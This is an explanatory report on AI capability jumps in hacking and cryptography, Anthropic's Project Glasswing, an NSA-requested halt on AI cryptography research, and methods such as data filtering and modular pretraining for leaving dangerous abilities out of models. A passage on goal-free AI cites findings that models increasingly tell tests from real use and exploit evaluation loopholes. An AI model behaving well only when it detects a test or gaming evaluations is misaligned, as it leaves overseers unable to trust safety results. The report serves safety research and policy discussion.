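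Evaluators can measure the size of a jump in capability after it happens. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in computer security, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. If the lead was seven months, a defender who had expected to finish preparing two months before the danger arrived would have finished five months after it.

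## What happened when AI became good at hacking and code-breaking?

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but didn't release it to the public. The model was so good at exploiting software flaws that the company first offered it to organisations that could use it to repair their own programs. Later that year, Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The government reportedly asked AI companies to stop looking for more weaknesses.

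Anthropic and the government each tried one half of differential technological development. Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start, and the government tried to slow one dangerous use of AI without slowing the rest of the field.

### Where the hacking skill came from

Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a scheme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* describes the model's strength in security as "a direct result" of its broader ability to understand and modify complex software. When Anthropic launched the model, it said that it hadn't explicitly trained these skills and that they came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is plausible, because a programmer who repairs a flaw and an intruder who exploits it both have to work out what the code does in situations its author never considered.

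Anthropic may in fact have trained the model on security tasks. Hacking suits reinforcement learning well because there is a huge supply of free software to practise on and a computer can easily check whether a break-in worked. The model also seems to have improved more in security and programming than in other subjects, as one would expect from targeted practice. But this is conjecture, and Anthropic knows what it trained the model on.

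The two accounts may differ less than they seem to, because fixing a memory error is both a coding exercise and a security exercise. A developer could therefore give a model a lot of practice relevant to hacking without intending to teach it to hack.

How the model learned to hack affects whether developers can avoid creating the same skill in other models. If Anthropic taught the model to hack, another developer could decide not to, and a regulator could forbid that kind of training. If the skill came from better programming, a company that improves its model's programming will also improve its hacking. General ability might also make hacking possible, with a little practice needed to make it reliable. A careful developer could then leave out the practice, but anyone else who obtained the model could add it.

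### How large the jump was

Epoch AI combined about fifteen security tests into one index and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. This estimate applies only to exploit development, which means turning a known flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead on the same index, with a 90 per cent range of one to five months.

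The April version of Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on harder tests. In one simulated attack by the UK's AI Security Institute, it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had ever succeeded. Epoch AI explains that some people had concluded the two models were equally good because some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and because both models scored near the maximum on many of the older tests.

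It is less clear that the model was much better at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws publicly recorded by 21 large organisations was 142 per cent above its 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But these organisations were also spending far more on the search, partly because Anthropic was paying. The security company AISLE reported that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities.

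An attacker needs to be able to both find flaws and exploit them. If earlier models could already find flaws, the missing skill was exploiting them, and someone measuring the two separately could have known to watch for it, though the date would still have surprised them.

Only one of the index's tests is explicitly about defence, so the index can't show whether defenders or attackers gained more, or provide an estimate of the spillover ratio. Skill at exploitation also helps defenders, because a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real and saves them from investigating false alarms.

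### Did the head start help?

If other leading developers had kept to the earlier trend, they would have reached the model's level in November 2026, about seven months after April. Epoch AI's range for that date runs from July 2026 to May 2027. In June, Anthropic expected many rivals to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Defenders therefore had perhaps a year at most, and possibly only a few months.

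Glasswing began with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined at the start. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and $4 million in donations to groups that work on the security of open-source software, which anyone may inspect and reuse.

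The partners found flaws very quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, reported that the partners had found more than ten thousand serious ones. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems and rated 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

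Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Its figures show how much work remains after a model reports a flaw.

| Stage | Serious flaws |
|---|---|
| The model reported a flaw and rated it serious | 6,202 |
| People checked the report | 1,752 |
| They confirmed that the flaw was real | 1,587 |
| They agreed that it was serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic told the software's maintainers | 530 |
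| The maintainers fixed it | 75 |

The last two figures include some flaws that Anthropic reported without fully checking, because maintainers had asked for them directly. If the unchecked reports are as accurate as the checked ones, the scan had found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed about 2 per cent of them.

That comparison is somewhat unfair, because Anthropic published it less than seven weeks after launching Glasswing, and maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone makes a flaw public. Anthropic also thinks it failed to count some repairs, but it accepts that the low number reflects a real problem. Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked the company to report flaws more slowly.

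Companies that could repair their own code moved much faster. In three weeks, business customers fixed more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on sale. Repairs were evidently limited more by the number of people with the time and authority to change the software than by the power of the model. Anthropic's initial budget didn't reflect this, since it offered up to 25 times as much in credits as in donations. Partners can also use the credits to write repairs, but credits don't give volunteers more time.

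A patch also protects only the people who install it, and it may show attackers where the flaw was. The defenders' head start therefore has to last until users install the patch, which can take years for industrial equipment.

Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. The project's maintainers had already examined the code with several AI tools, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than earlier ones. This counts against the more dramatic claims about the model, but it is good news for defenders, because a well-maintained program can become hard to attack if repeated searches leave little for a stronger model to find. However, curl is only one program and is unusually well tested, so the result is weak evidence about other software.

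In June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It also said it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. That month it released a new model, Mythos 5, which Epoch AI considers modestly better than its predecessor.

The US government then put export controls on Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5. According to Corgea's *the crypto wars are back this time over ai models*, the order cut off every foreign national, including Anthropic's foreign employees, until the government lifted it three weeks later. Corgea sells security software and opposed the controls, but it rightly points out that such an order blocks foreign hospitals as well as hackers.

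Glasswing probably reduced risk overall, because software companies repaired many flaws before models comparable to Mythos Preview became common. It is less clear how much of this required Mythos Preview, since companies might have made many of the repairs with the same money and attention and models already on sale. The reduction in risk is also hard to measure, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

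### From faulty programs to faulty mathematics

One of the flaws Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, an encryption library that runs on billions of devices. An attacker could have used the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked genuine. The encryption method itself was sound, and programmers fixed the mistake in the code.

A weakness in the mathematics is much harder to deal with. Most secure websites rely on one of two methods, RSA or elliptic curves. An RSA key contains a very large number made by multiplying two secret primes, and anyone who can recover the primes can read the messages or forge a signature. Elliptic curves depend on a different problem that mathematicians also believe is hard. If someone finds a fast way to solve either problem, programmers can't patch the flaw, and everyone who uses that method has to switch to another.

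### What the government and the companies disclosed

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which both breaks codes and protects the US government's secrets, joined two other agencies in announcing the AI companies' discoveries. The agencies said the discoveries affected "some cryptography currently in use", but that recent advances posed no immediate and widespread threat to it.

The NSA used stronger language in its own notice that day, calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Both descriptions can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, though the agencies haven't explained the difference.

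Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed in the underlying mathematics. They did not affect the new encryption standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and the companies did not consider them an immediate threat to the public. The companies did not name any cipher or disclose their methods.

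In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026), cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian collected what outsiders said about the missing details. He warns that some of their claims may not be based on any inside knowledge.

| Claim | Who made it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The discoveries affect some encryption in use | Three US agencies | Official statement |
| The weaknesses are mathematical and spare the new standards | Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own research |
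| It is safest to assume that RSA and elliptic curves are both affected | Matthew Prince, head of Cloudflare | Cloudflare had a private briefing |
| An ordinary computer may be able to attack 256-bit elliptic curves | Filippo Valsorda, who maintains encryption software | The methods that the NSA told operators to remove |
| P-256, a very common elliptic curve, is "broken" | Bruce Schneier, a security expert | An unnamed source |

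Only the first two rows come from official or first-hand sources. Valsorda's inference is clever but uncertain. Matishak and Martin point out that the NSA wrote its guidance mainly for classified and military networks, where none of the listed methods are approved, and that the guidance doesn't describe any of them as broken. The list may therefore reflect existing policy rather than a new discovery. Rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, but *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises press reports that the widely used 2,048-bit version was not broken.

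The word "broken" can also mislead, because cryptographers apply it to any method that can be attacked faster than its designers intended, even if nobody could carry out the attack. The best known attack on P-256 with an ordinary computer takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. If a discovery cut that to 2¹⁰⁰, cryptographers would call P-256 broken, but a machine doing a billion billion steps a second would still need about 40,000 years. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) makes the general point that a mathematical breakthrough doesn't necessarily break the encryption people use.

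### Did mathematical skill lead to code-breaking?

In their joint statement, the agencies wrote that the newest models could solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and that these abilities had "real implications" for encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the companies told the government they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help unlock encryption. The companies had not cracked encryption, but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares this progress to the models' unexpectedly fast progress in the rest of mathematics.

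It is documented that officials and companies see a link, and that the weaknesses are mathematical. But it is only an inference that training in general mathematics produced the skill at code-breaking, because neither company has published what it trained these models on or compared them with models that had less mathematical training. The inference is still strong, since attacking a cipher consists largely of using the number theory and algebra that the models had learned.

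The discoveries also depended on people deciding to look for them. The companies say they test their models' cryptographic abilities before release, so someone set the models to work on ciphers and paid for the computing. Even if the models gained the ability by accident during training, the government could try to stop such searches.

### A safeguard designed for another threat

Governments were already replacing RSA and elliptic curves because of the threat from quantum computers. NIST began work on post-quantum standards in 2016 and published the first ones in 2024. These standards rest on different mathematics, so they also protect against the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found. Nobody needed to predict in 2016 that AI would find weaknesses in existing encryption, because a replacement protects people from any attack that works only on the old method.

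The standards for the safeguard existed, but many organisations had yet to install them. Matishak and Martin report that an order President Trump signed in June requires the most important systems to use the new methods to exchange keys by 2030 and to sign documents by 2031, and gives government agencies until 2035 to finish. After their discoveries, Anthropic and OpenAI moved their own deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027.

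For secrets, even 2030 may be too late. The NSA warns that adversaries are already storing encrypted messages to read once they have the means. The Canadian cryptographer Michele Mosca expressed the problem as a simple inequality. If information must stay secret for *x* years, the replacement takes *y* years and a practical attack arrives in *z* years, then some secrets will leak whenever:

*x* + *y* > *z*

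Suppose a hospital must protect its records for ten years and finishes replacing its encryption in four. Records it sends with the old encryption in year four must stay secret until year fourteen, so an attack that arrives in year ten will expose some of them, six years after the hospital finished the replacement. Forged signatures are less of a problem, because a forger can use the attack only while people still trust the old signature method.

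AI may also weaken the replacement, post-quantum cryptography. On 30 November, Anthropic published research on lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. The company said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but lowered its long-term confidence in the more structured kinds of lattice. Soghoian reports that outside cryptographers found the work interesting but not a threat to encryption in use, and NIST said it remained confident in its standards. NIST has also chosen some methods that don't use lattices, which now looks prudent.

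### The halt

Two people told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. One of them said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October and Google's had nearly stopped in November. VandeHei, whose account appeared the same day, was less sure that every company had complied. Neither the NSA nor the companies have confirmed the request.

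Reuters reported that the NSA is also considering permanent rules. People in the AI industry might need security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography, the agency would see significant findings first, and companies would have to limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech & Security* (2026) adds that the plan would cut academic researchers off from AI tools for this work, and questions the agency's legal authority.

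The main argument for the halt is that a discovery can leak. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. A stolen method would be useful immediately, while replacing the world's encryption takes years. The halt also shares some features that made the 1974 pause on recombinant DNA practical, since only a few companies can do the most advanced work and they can identify the experiments to stop. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies do this research and who sees the results.

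Soghoian calls the halt unwise and says "it won't work anyway". He wants the government to brief cryptographers and let them speak, and he wants NIST to lead because much of the field distrusts the NSA. The NSA's two jobs also conflict, because it could use a weakness it sees first for spying before anyone repairs it. Soghoian also worries that secrecy is causing panic and that organisations rushing to replace their encryption will break important systems.

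Other critics argue that restricting research would hurt defenders. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, argues that people will be more exposed if researchers can't look for weaknesses. A few days before the press reported the halt, the cryptographer Matt Blaze (2026) wrote that the field improves because people make inconvenient discoveries, and that "we can't declare a moratorium on breaking ciphers." Anthropic and OpenAI made a similar case in their joint statement, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who wrote that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

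Much of this disagreement is about whether further research would speed up the replacement of old encryption. Suppose the replacement takes 36 months, American companies would find a practical attack in 12 months if they continued their research, and a foreign rival would find it independently in 21 months. The table shows the exposure in months, based on these made-up numbers.

| | Companies stop | Companies continue and keep the attack secret | Companies continue and the rival steals it |
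|---|---|---|---|
| Research doesn't speed up the replacement | 15 | 15 | 24 |
| Research brings the replacement forward by 12 months | 15 | 3 | 12 |

If research doesn't help defenders, stopping is safer, because continuing only adds the risk of theft. But if each discovery leads people to move faster, stopping is worse even if theft is certain. Stopping doesn't delay the rival's own discovery in either case.

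The events of 2026 give some support to the second row. The discoveries led Anthropic and OpenAI to bring their deadlines forward by years, and Reuters reported that Google and Mozilla also sped up after the December warning. Another warning might add less because everyone has already heard the first. Further research would still help test the new standards, since people come to trust a cipher when it survives attacks. A halt that covers attacks on post-quantum methods would leave people rushing to adopt encryption that hasn't been fully tested with the best available tools.

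A short halt on publishing practical attacks against old encryption therefore seems easier to justify than a general halt on research. The publication halt would reduce the danger of a leak and let cryptographers keep testing the replacements. The reported request appears to have been broader, though its exact terms are secret.

Even a well-designed halt only stops researchers from using the models to attack ciphers. Companies can still train the models in mathematics and programming, and if the skill at code-breaking does come from those subjects, it will keep growing during the halt. A later model might need only days to make the discoveries that researchers put off for a year, and anyone with access to it could ask it the same questions. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption, but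 those safeguards don't bind developers in other countries.

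## Can a lab build in useful abilities and leave out dangerous ones?

The halt on cryptography research restricted what people did with models that already existed. A developer can also try earlier to build a model that never gains the dangerous ability. The developer can change the training text, the part of the model that stores the knowledge, the tasks the model practises or the kind of system being built. These methods work best on knowledge found in a small, recognisable part of the training data, and much less well on broad skills such as programming.

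### Removing dangerous text before training

A developer can filter documents about a dangerous subject out of the training text before pretraining. The usual alternatives modify a finished model. The developer can train it to refuse certain questions, which leaves the knowledge in the parameters, or adjust the parameters so that it does badly on the subject, which researchers call unlearning. A little further training often reverses both refusal training and unlearning.

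*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). The researchers tried to keep biology that might help someone make a weapon out of the training data. A program searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen", and the stricter filter deleted any document that contained at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the pretraining documents. For the last stage of training, a gentler filter passed the flagged documents to a small language model, which kept the harmless ones. This two-step filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training.

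O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did no better than chance on one test of weapon-related biology, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as common sense and reading comprehension. The effect largely persisted after further training on 300 million tokens of text about the subject, more than ten times as much as the best existing safeguards could withstand. Someone with the computing power for that much training could probably do more, but good text may be harder to get. The text collection used in this experiment was part of a project that cost more than $200,000.

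The filtered models still did well when a question came with a passage containing the answer, so a model with a search tool could look up what the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could do the same search without the model. That is a good reply for a single fact, but a weaker one if the model can find and combine hundreds of documents. Adding a second safeguard after training helped, but no tested combination withstood every attack.

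Anthropic got more modest results when it removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*). Accuracy on related multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant drop in general science, prose or programming. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's margin over chance by a third. But even the unfiltered model did little better than guessing, so the experiment can't show how well filtering would work on a much more capable one.

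Chen and colleagues also found that it is hard to predict how well a filter will work. Adding the classifier that was best at recognising harmful sample documents made their filter less effective, and the resulting model did slightly better on weapons questions than one with no filtering.

Anthropic has since become more doubtful about filtering for chemical and biological weapons, according to a member of its safeguards staff. Removing only the most specific information had a small effect, and removing enough to matter would probably have made the models much less useful for science. The company gave few details, so it isn't clear whether larger models, harder tests or a different filter explain why its conclusion differs from that of O'Brien and colleagues. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI filtered hazardous biological knowledge out of a model it released for anyone to download, but that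 AI companies avoid revealing how they pretrain their models, for competitive reasons and out of concern about copyright.

Filtering is simpler when the data already have reliable labels. In 2025, the Arc Institute and its partners released Evo 2, a model trained on about 9 trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life. Its developers left out viruses that infect humans, other animals or plants, and kept those that infect bacteria. This was fairly easy because scientists record which hosts a virus infects. The model was poor at predicting the sequences of the excluded viruses. In the same year, scientists used Evo models to design complete viruses that kill bacteria, and 16 of them worked. Such viruses might eventually help doctors treat infections that resist antibiotics. Other researchers later restored some of the missing ability, so the exclusion is only a partial safeguard.

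### Finer filters and active suppression

Deleting a whole document also removes its harmless sentences, while a document that passes the filter may contain a few dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in and tried to keep the models from learning it while still letting them learn biology. After token filtering, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents deleted instead, it did as well as an ordinary model trained with about one-thirtieth.

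Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that slip through. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, learned some basic French from scraps of it in English web pages.

A developer can also use some of the deleted text to push the model away from the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, once every 50 training steps, took a step that made some of the removed text less likely, whereas ordinary training makes the correct text more likely. The table shows their results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns give the increase in loss on each kind of question compared with an unfiltered model, so larger numbers mean worse performance. The last column shows how much medical text the model needed to match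 the unfiltered model on medical articles.

| Method | Medicine | Biology | Medical text needed to recover (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 |
| Delete tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | 0.23 |
| Delete documents, then unlearn | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 |
| Delete documents and suppress during training | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the lost knowledge about 20 times harder to restore than filtering alone did, with slightly more damage to the models' knowledge of biology. But restoring it still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the text these models saw in pretraining. Suppression is a much better safeguard than unlearning, but anyone with the parameters and a modest amount of the right text can still undo it. It therefore protects best when the missing text is hard to get, which medical text isn't.

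### Confining knowledge to a removable part

Filtering also makes a model less useful to people who need the removed knowledge, such as vaccine researchers. Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities. A developer could train a separate model for each group of users, but that would be very expensive.

A newer approach stores sensitive knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can switch off. During training, text about a chosen subject mainly changes a reserved set of parameters, and other text changes the rest. Setting the reserved parameters to zero afterwards removes much of what the model learned about the subject. *Gradient Routing* (2024) reports a test of an early version on virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Removing the reserved parameters and then retraining on some virology text left the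 model's loss 0.182 higher on biology relevant to weapons, but only 0.032 higher on general educational text.

This approach can work even when some text is unlabelled. Once the reserved parameters have begun to specialise, unlabelled text on the same subject tends to change them too. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Beyond Data Filtering* with small models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved parameters but left a fifth of it, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they removed those parameters, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million tokens of Spanish. In a larger test on Wikipedia, removing biology in this way carried a computing penalty of about 5 per cent, because the model learned everything else slightly more slowly.

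In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) gave one model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A developer can switch each module on or off, so a single training run gives 16 possible combinations. In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off a module had nearly the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training text from the start. When only half the training text was labelled, the modules did better than filtering. With the relevant module off, the model predicted text on the removed subject as well as an ordinary model 60 per cent of the way through training. The filtered model did as well as an ordinary model 85 per cent of the way through. Much of an ordinary model's early progress on any subject comes from learning how language works, which partly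 explains why even the lower figure is as high as 60 per cent.

If this works in the largest models, a company could give virologists a version with virology knowledge and everyone else a version without it. The company could then favour defenders more precisely than Anthropic could with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had to offer or withhold as a whole. The company would still have to decide whom to trust and keep the full model from being stolen.

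The cybersecurity result doesn't show that a lab can leave out the ability to hack. Roland and colleagues measured how well the model predicted research papers about security, not whether it could break into a computer. The module learned from those papers, while the main part of the model learned to program from a large collection of ordinary code, so a model could lose the vocabulary of the security profession and still be good at finding mistakes in a program. They also say that clean separation may be impossible when useful and dangerous abilities overlap substantially, and that they don't know whether the separation would survive later training.

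### Choosing what the model practises

That last uncertainty matters because, as Bengio and colleagues report, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers use after a model's initial training. One of the most important is reinforcement learning, for which someone has to build or buy each set of practice tasks, called an environment, and write the program that scores the model's attempts.

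A developer decides which tasks to include in training, how often the model practises them and what earns a reward. For example, it can leave out exercises in breaking into computers and reward the model for fixing security flaws, or include mathematical proofs but no attacks on ciphers. The developer loses little by omitting a task that has no commercial use.

A developer can remove some training tasks but can't choose what else the model learns from the rest. In one case, practice at maths made a small model better at programming. Some tasks that train a model to repair software also give it practice at attacking software, and removing all of them would make the model worse at programming, which customers value highly. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of this trade-off between safety and usefulness.

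A lab can measure how much its choice of training tasks affects hacking ability by training two copies of a model that differ only in whether they are trained on security tasks. Suppose, hypothetically, that the model passes 20 per cent of a hacking test before reinforcement learning. The copy trained only on ordinary programming then passes 50 per cent, and the copy also trained on security passes 65 per cent. Leaving out the security tasks would avoid 15 of the 45 points gained, but the other 30 would still come from programming. A regulator could use these figures to judge whether a rule against training on hacking tasks would achieve much. The experiment requires an extra training run, and using small models to save money might give the wrong answer for large ones.

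### Building narrow systems

A developer can avoid most unintended abilities by building a system that does only one job. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from the sequence of its building blocks. It learned mainly from about 170,000 structures that scientists had determined in laboratories, and by 2022 its developers had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. GraphCast, a weather model from the same company, learned from about 40 years of weather records and, like AlphaFold 2, cannot write programs or plan crimes.

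Narrow systems can still be dangerous. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals used a narrow drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules. Its developers could hardly have left out knowledge of toxicity, because they needed it to avoid harmful drugs. But a narrow system's dangers are easier to foresee, because a reviewer can list the things it does and ask who might want each of them, which is impossible for a general-purpose model.

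The usual objection is that general models overtake narrow ones, as happened in competition mathematics. In 2024 Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with two specialised systems, and a year later general-purpose models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold. Mythos Preview, the leading model in computer security in early 2026, was also general-purpose.

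Biology shows that the objection doesn't hold everywhere. In January 2026 Google DeepMind published AlphaGenome, a specialised model that predicts how changes in DNA affect gene activity. It matched or beat the best earlier models on nearly all of its tests. A likely reason biology differs from mathematics and programming is that much of what AlphaGenome learned came from laboratory measurements that don't appear in ordinary text. Mathematicians and programmers write down most of what they do, so a language model can learn from it.

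General models also sell better, because one product can serve a lawyer, a student and a programmer. By early 2026 at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company can spread the cost of training a general model over its many users, while the market for a model of gene activity is small. Governments could pay for narrow systems that the market neglects, but this wouldn't stop companies from building general ones. A general model can also use a narrow one as a tool, which gives whoever controls them the abilities of both.

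### AI that answers but doesn't act

Some researchers would keep AI broad but limit its independence. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who helped found the Future of Life Institute, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the greatest danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality and intelligence. He wants developers to build "tool AI", which may have one or two of these but not all three. AlphaFold, for example, is highly intelligent in its field but neither general nor autonomous.

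Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, proposed a more specific design in 2025 called Scientist AI. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions and say how likely each answer is. The system would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. Bengio also wants to use it as a guard for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the probability was too high.

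The case for building AI systems without goals has become stronger in one respect. The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, developers may release it without knowing how it will behave in real use. A system with no goals would have no reason to behave differently during tests, provided that developers can build one.

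But commercial pressure favors agents over tools. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that tools tend to become agents, because an AI that can run its own experiments and carry out its own plans is more useful than one that only gives advice. The events of 2026 fit this argument, since Mythos Preview would have been much less useful for scanning software if a person had had to direct every step. A tool is also fairly easy to turn into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and having another program carry out the answer.

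Removing autonomy also does little to prevent misuse by people. A system with no goals could still tell an intruder where a hospital's software is vulnerable, so its developer would need another safeguard to control which questions it answers. Scientist AI is therefore mainly a proposal for keeping AI under human control, and a funder who wanted to separate defensive from offensive knowledge would still need a way to do so.

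### Facts and skills

The successful separations mostly involved facts. O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering worked much better for weapon-related biology than for toxic language in other researchers' experiments. They suggest this is because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, while a model needs no special knowledge to be offensive. Similarly, culturing a particular germ requires specific information about it, but a hacker looking for an unknown flaw in a program mostly needs to understand programs. A developer can't remove that understanding without making the model a bad programmer.

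This suggests that useful abilities are easier to separate from dangerous ones where harm depends on specific facts than where it depends on a general skill. Funders should then find it easier to reduce the spillover from a better general model in parts of biology than in computer security. The rule is useful but has exceptions in both directions.

The skill of writing Lisp is one exception. Roland and colleagues could confine much of it to a module even though the rest of the model had learned other programming languages. Some attacks on computers also depend on facts that a filter could remove, such as the workings of one manufacturer's industrial equipment. But a good programmer can learn Lisp from a manual, so a more capable model might quickly recover the skill if given one.

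Causing harm with toxic chemicals depends partly on specific facts that a filter could easily find. But drug developers need many of the same facts, so a lab can't filter out the dangerous ability and keep the useful one. Anthropic has doubts about filtering biology and chemistry for the same reason.

Filtering also can't remove a fact that nobody has written down. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in encryption and the software flaws that Mythos Preview found were new discoveries, so there were no documents about them to delete. A developer could have prevented these discoveries only by weakening the skills that led to them.

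The boundary between facts and skills may move as models improve. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data that has passed a filter. A weak model that has never read about a laboratory method doesn't know it, but a stronger one might work out parts of it from ordinary textbooks. The developer would then have to choose between removing the textbooks and accepting the ability.

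## What can funders support without knowing where abilities will appear next?

If labs can't reliably leave out dangerous skills, funders have to expect some surprises. They can still prepare by supporting safeguards that protect people against a whole class of harm, whichever ability makes the harm possible. Three tests help to identify such safeguards:

- Does the safeguard work whatever produced the threat? If so, nobody has to forecast which ability will appear next.
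- Can people start installing it before the threat arrives? An early start lengthens the lead in the exposure model.
- Does the work help attackers little? Work of this kind has a low spillover ratio.

Post-quantum cryptography passes all three tests, and it also protects against AI discoveries that nobody expected when cryptographers began work on it. Five other safeguards have more mixed results.

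| Safeguard | Works whatever produced the threat | Installation can start early | Helps attackers little |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air and protective equipment | Yes, for germs that spread through the air | Yes | Yes |
| DNA-synthesis screening | Mostly, if the order resembles a known danger | Yes | Yes, if the list of dangers stays secret |
| Formally verified software | Yes, for flaws that the proof covers | Yes, but slowly | Yes for the software, less clearly for AI that writes proofs |
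| AI tools for forecasting and judgement | Yes, if somebody acts on the advice | Partly | Doubtful |
| AI alignment research | Yes for AI that misbehaves, no for people who misuse it | Partly | Depends on the project |

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is the best-known programme for building safeguards like these. He proposed it in November 2023 in an essay called "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) describes as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin wanted to favour technologies that make it easier to defend against physical attacks, diseases, hackers or misinformation, rather than speed up technology in general, as Andreessen wanted.

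In Buterin's *d/acc* (2025), the "d" also stands for "decentralized and democratic". He doesn't want safety to depend on trustworthy people being in charge, because governments and companies can be the source of the danger. National surveillance might catch a terrorist with a virus, but air filters also protect people from an accident at a government laboratory. Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) opposes a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of their rivals and use the lead to make AI safe. He thinks this is no different from openly racing for dominance, and prefers strategies that would make the world better if everyone followed them.

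The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people in AI safety. They argued that building defences might be enough if powerful AI were half a century away, but that superintelligence could arrive within several years, so someone also has to slow the dangerous technology. He accepts part of this and would make the people who use, supply or develop an AI liable for the damage it does. He also suggests liability for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks while causing a catastrophe. That would give power companies and hospitals a reason to secure their computers even if nobody can predict the attack. Buterin sees such rules as a way to gain time for building defences, since something that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

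### Clean air and protective equipment

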